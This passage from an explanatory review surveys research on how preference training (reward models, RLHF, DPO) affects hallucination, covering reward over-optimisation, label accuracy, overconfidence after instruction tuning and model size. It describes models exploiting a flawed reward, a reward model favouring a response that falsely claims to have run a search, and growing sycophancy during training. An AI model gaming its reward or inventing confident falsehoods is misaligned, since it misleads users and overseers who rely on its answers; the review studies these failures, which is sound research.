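None of these curves measures hallucination. The gold model stands in for human judges, so a false claim that the judges would have missed doesn't lower the score. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose a response that only appears to be what they want, and that their experiment can't capture this. If judges overlook invented details, hallucination could increase from the first steps of training, before the gold score peaks.

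### Better rewards and more comparisons

A larger reward model is harder to exploit but can still reward a falsehood. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained to rank responses often improved more with size than models trained to imitate good examples. Bai and colleagues later found that larger reward models were also more robust. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one.

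Even so, their reward models strongly preferred the wrong response in a test about how Americans elect a president. In one response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the other, it claimed to have done the search and gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. Researchers had written both responses by hand, so the pair was unlike the reward models' training data. The result still shows that a confident falsehood can score higher than an honest "I don't know", which creates the same pressure towards guessing that appears in short answers.

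More comparisons help too, but repeating the same ones may not. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily after that. Using four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, but making four passes over the original set gave no improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the number of comparisons and the distance the model moves as separate budgets, because a given amount of data can justify moving the model only a limited distance. Its results are theoretical, and it leaves accurate scaling laws to later work.

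The accuracy of preference labels can matter as much as their number. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) added a term to DPO that favours the more factual answer. On Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 3.2% with this term alone, and 0.8% when the labels were also swapped in pairs where the hallucinated answer had been preferred. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs gave 3.6%, so reaching the lowest rate took both changes. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary DPO did about as well once the labels were corrected, so the best method may differ between models.

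Better SFT examples can make up for missing training stages. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. DPO increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and verifiable-reward training then raised the share of claims that were supported. But the same pretrained model, given only SFT on examples matched to what it already knew, achieved a higher share than any of the Olmo 3 checkpoints while making about as many supported claims.

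### Hallucination during longer training

Ouyang and colleagues doubled the training of their smallest model from 256,000 to 512,000 responses and repeated the run three times with different random seeds. The model's scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP started above GPT-3's and drifted slightly below them. The training included pretraining text, but this didn't fully prevent the decline. These are F1 scores, so the decline may reflect a change in style as well as more invention. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, the sycophancy gap between marking guides also widened as training went on.

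DPO can push a model too far if training continues, because its loss has no minimum. The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Increasing $z$ always lowers the loss, although by less and less. At $z=2$, the gradient with respect to $z$ is still 12% of its maximum size. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have by then grown by a factor of about 500 million.

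Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this growing gap makes models confident about things they don't know. They asked five pairs of pretrained and instruction-trained models 22,267 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. After instruction training, these confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B and from 104 to 2,061 in Qwen3-14B. The share of equally confident answers that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 25.6% in the smaller model, and only slightly less, from 3.7% to 23.5%, in the larger one, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

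Those comparisons include SFT and every later stage, so they don't isolate preference training. The chat format matters too. Huang and colleagues separately gave three instruction-trained models the same prompts as the pretrained models, without the chat format. This eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. These results seem to conflict with their conclusion that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the overconfidence.

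They also ran DPO for several passes over the data with Mistral-7B, using both the standard loss and a version that limits how wide the gap can grow. The limit depends on how uncertain the model is and has no effect until the gap gets large. Adding the limit cut confident errors by up to 35.3%, or 850 errors, which implies a fall from about 2,400 to 1,560. Scores on general reasoning tests held steady. This is good evidence that an unlimited gap contributes to confident hallucination during long DPO runs, at least in one model of modest size.

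### Knowledge, caution and exploiting the reward

Larger models might gain more because they have learned more facts. Preference training can shift a model from a myth towards its correction if the model has learned both, but it can do little if the model has learned only the myth. InstructGPT's results fit this explanation: the three SFT models scored within 2 points of each other on TruthfulQA and separated only after PPO, perhaps because the largest had learned facts that its answers didn't yet reflect. The explanation has limits, though, as Olmo 2's and Tülu 3's PopQA scores were flat.

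Larger models might also be better at recognising what they don't know. For the largest InstructGPT model trained with PPO alone, switching from the plain prompt to the cautious one reduced false answers from 24.5% to 5.6% and truthful, informative ones from 75.2% to 58.8%. If it had withheld 35.6% of its answers at random, about 16% would still have been false and only 48% truthful and informative. So the model mostly withheld answers that were likely to be wrong, assuming the automatic scorer labelled them correctly. The smallest model almost never withheld an answer, and there is no comparable measurement of how well it recognises what it doesn't know.

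The limited evidence is against the third possibility, that larger models find more ways to exploit a faulty reward. Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one gained less from the training, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly identical. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence about today's much larger models. The later DPO study found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so if longer answers contain more false claims, small models could be at greater risk.

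### Comparing released models of different sizes

Most people see the effect of size only in finished models, which differ in almost every other way too. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Larger models did so less often, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and error rate. But one of the smaller models, Mamba-Codestral, had a lower rate than any other model in its size class. It was the only one without the usual transformer architecture, which may be why. Like other comparisons of finished models, this one can't show that preference training works better in larger models.

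Even within one model family, final scores don't show which stage of training produced a difference. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the pretrained models' scores for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 33.3% with 7 billion parameters to 50.2% with 70 billion. A large chat model could therefore score higher than a small one without having gained more from preference training. In a separate evaluation, *Truth Forest* (2023) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.5 to 58.6 between the pretrained and chat versions. That large gain includes the effect of SFT as well as preference training, and a result for one model size can't show how the effect changes with size.

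A fair comparison would use the same SFT examples, preference pairs and reward model for every model size, and would count false claims at regular intervals during training. It would also need a definition of "the same amount of training". In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the 6-billion-parameter model had moved less from its starting point than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps. Stopping both at the same step would therefore mean comparing models that had changed by different amounts, while stopping them at the same KL divergence would mean training the large model for more steps.
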